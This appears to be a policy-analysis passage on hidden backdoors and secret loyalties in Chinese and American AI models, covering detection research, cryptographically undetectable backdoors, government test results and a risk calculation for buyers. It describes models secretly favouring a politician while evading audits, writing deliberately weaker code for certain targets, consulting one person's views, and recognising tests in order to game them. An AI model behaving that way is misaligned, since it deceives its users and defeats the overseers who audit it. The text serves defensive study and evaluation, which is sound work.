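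Real incidents are harder to interpret. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) examines a case in which Alibaba's Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing. One attempt isn't enough to tell whether an agent followed a planted instruction or misunderstood its task, so Check Point replayed the moment 64 times. A firewall that allows connections only to approved addresses would protect the agent's owner in either case by blocking the upload.

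### What researchers can plant and detect

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range of hidden behaviours, from a fixed trigger with a fixed response to a full secret loyalty that needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought a full secret loyalty was not yet possible. Researchers have now built a hidden behaviour that falls between these two extremes.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen to favour one politician. If a user had extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians. They then tried to expose the loyalty by prompting the models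 in five ways. They succeeded only when the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best result was 17 percent.

Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model picked out poisoned examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though with less precision as their share fell. Usually only the developer can run this check, because most open-weight releases leave out the training data. A state that works through the developer can therefore avoid the most effective test, while an outsider who poisons public text has to get past it.

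People who have a model's weights can also search them for a backdoor trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 200 times as many (2.8 trillion, as Woodward and Rogoyski note).

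Microsoft's method relies on a model having memorised its poisoned examples and repeating some of them when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a different backdoor, and only one of the 512 generated texts was related to it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examined two small models and recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone in all 14 cases with ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 where the attacker had prepared for this method.

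A backdoor may be easier to detect when it is triggered. In some experiments, simple probes of a model's internal activity separated normal from triggered behaviour almost perfectly, without any information about the trigger. But those backdoors were not built to evade probes, and an intelligence agency would know about this research. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend several layers of defence: securing the developer's systems, auditing the data, testing the model, and monitoring it in use in case the first three have failed.

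### A trigger that only a key-holder can use

Only someone who knew the secret number d could use the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a machine-learning model can have a backdoor with the same property.

Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret signing key and adds a hidden check to the model. If a few unimportant digits in an application, such as the last digits of the amount, form a valid digital signature on the rest, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Let h(x) be the honest model's answer to application x. The altered model's answer is

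h′(x) = the company's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature,
h′(x) = h(x), otherwise.

To find even one application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible without the key. Testing more applications doesn't help. Someone who obtains a few doctored applications still can't make a new one. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor.

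However, an inspector with access to the weights could find the signature check. The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues removes that clue for certain simple models. The company trains the model correctly on the bank's data, but it replaces the random numbers used in training with numbers that only look random. Even an inspector with the weights and the training data then has no efficient way to tell the model from one without a backdoor.

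As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the weakness comes from letting the designer choose some apparently random numbers, and the remedy is again to take that choice away. The bank can supply its own random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the company used them. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training itself, and they don't help a customer who also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

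Language models are far more complicated than the models in that second proof. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to them in theory. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues built a version for modern image-recognition networks, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. They also describe a 2024 backdoor design for language models. Nobody can find its trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, but the design doesn't fully hide the backdoor's existence.

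Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoned labels alone can't produce a trigger reserved for a key-holder. If a model learns a secret rule purely from training examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training process and learn the rule too. The backdoor can still be hard to find, because the defender first needs examples of the trigger.

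To plant such a backdoor, an attacker needs control over the weights or the randomness in training, which normally requires the developer's help or an intruder inside the company. The United States is best placed to get that help from American developers, and China from Chinese ones. The "nobody but us" assumption could still fail, as it did at Juniper, because anyone able to alter the model could add their own backdoor. If the weights are open, anyone can add a backdoor to a copy and distribute it.

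### Tests of Chinese and American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, has published the most detailed comparisons. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises its tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. When testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

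CAISI's key findings do not include a backdoor. Any criminal can exploit a model that is easy to hijack, including against Chinese users, so the weakness looks more like careless engineering than espionage. British inspectors reached the same conclusion about Huawei's code. Not all Chinese models share the weakness. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks tested worked on that model, though closed American models held out longer against attacks designed for them.

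CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, and the commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when announcing the DeepSeek results. Sceptics can download the same weights and repeat the tests. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its results don't cover Z.ai's hosted service, where the risk of surveillance is greater.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the American security company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of extra words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. The Hacker News (2025) reports that 19 percent of the code was vulnerable without the extra words, and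 27.2 percent had severe flaws when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet.

The Tibet figure apparently rests on about 250 tests, and among 121 sets of words, a few are likely to stand out by chance. The similar results for the Uyghurs and Falun Gong are better evidence of a real effect. CrowdStrike, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, considered deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested, plausibly, that training the model to follow the party line had also taught it to associate these words with something bad. Chinese intelligence might well want flaws in a Tibetan group's software, but it would be unlikely to choose a trigger that anyone can discover by typing a banned word.

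A later result is closer to what American officials fear. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19 percent more likely to be hackable. The gap doesn't prove intent, since it could come from associations in the training text, but the contractor would have to repair the flaws either way.

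Nobody seems to have published the reverse test, in which an American model writes code for an Iranian or Brazilian ministry. CAISI tests American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. For example, NIST's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking compares the "CCP alignment score" of models from both countries. A Brazilian buyer might also want to know how closely those models follow the US government's positions.

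There is some evidence of personal influence on an American model. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares the DeepSeek finding with the behaviour of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that a deployed frontier model regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which matches press accounts of Grok looking up Musk's opinions. Users could see this bias for themselves, and nothing suggests that a government asked for it.

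Nobody has publicly shown a state-planted backdoor in an American or Chinese AI model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that there had never been solid evidence for the feared backdoors in Chinese models. A Rest of World article reached the same conclusion in August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but it was describing a risk rather than reporting a backdoor it had found. The US government backed away in court from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed copies of Claude.

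The fact that no backdoor has been found is only weak reassurance. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards but did not set out to find hidden triggers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models now recognise tests almost as often as American ones do, so a model with a hidden behaviour might suppress it during a test. Still, detection methods can find behaviours that a developer trained in. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested its method on a small Qwen model, and the largest anomaly it found was censorship of Chinese politics.

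### Three users and four options

A rough calculation can show how much the safest choice depends on the user. Take a US agency, a German manufacturer, and a Brazilian ministry preparing for trade talks with Washington. Each can choose an American or a Chinese model, and either use it as a hosted service or run open weights on its own machines. For each option,

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it stays hidden × harm.

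An attempt means the developer's government tries, within five years, to use the model against this user by reading its prompts or planting a behaviour. Harm ranges from 0 to 100. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| | US agency | German manufacturer | Brazilian ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, hosted | 0.02 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.16 | 0.10 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 | 0.40 × 0.8 × 60 = 19.2 |
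| American, open-weight | 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 | 0.01 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.15 | 0.03 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.9 |
| Chinese, hosted | 0.60 × 0.9 × 100 = 54 | 0.40 × 0.9 × 80 = 28.8 | 0.30 × 0.9 × 50 = 13.5 |
| Chinese, open-weight | 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 80 = 2 | 0.03 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.75 |

The table assumes that attempts on hosted services stay hidden more often in China, where leaks are rarer, and that attempts on open weights are easier to discover because anyone can examine the file.

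The US agency should choose an American model, whether hosted or open-weight. Chinese open weights would match the American hosted service only if the chance of a backdoor attempt were about 0.3 percent instead of 10 percent, and no existing test could show that.

The German manufacturer does best with American open weights. Chinese open weights come second, barely ahead of the American hosted service. Those two switch places if the chance that Beijing plants something rises from 5 percent to more than 6 percent, or if the harm rises from 80 to 100, as it might if the company lets the model control factory machines.

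The American hosted service is the worst option for the Brazilian ministry because the table puts the chance that Washington will try to read the prompts at 40 percent. If that chance were below about 28 percent, the Chinese service would be the worst. A ministry preparing for talks with Beijing might reasonably swap the American and Chinese figures. The two open-weight options are too close to rank with numbers this rough.

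The most important assumption is that governments plant behaviours in weights much less often than they read prompts. The US government targets hundreds of thousands of people and groups under Section 702, and nobody has shown a planted behaviour, but the known cases are a biased sample. If the US government were as likely to plant a behaviour as to read prompts, the ministry's score for American open weights would rise from 0.9 to 12, and open weights would lose most of their advantage over the hosted service. The formula also treats the first two factors as independent, although an agency that expects to be discovered is less likely to try.

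The table leaves out the risk that a government cuts off a hosted service, as happened in June 2026. If the German manufacturer sees a 10 percent chance of another cutoff and rates the harm at 40, this adds 4 points to the American hosted service, for a total of 6.4. Chinese open weights would then be the better choice unless the chance of a planted behaviour exceeded 16 percent. However, users of open weights have to run the model themselves and may have to accept a less capable one. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

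Ordinary security flaws can also matter more than anything in the table. A manufacturer that chooses an agent criminals can easily hijack may lose more to them than to either government. It can test for that weakness before buying, but it can't yet test reliably for a planted trigger.
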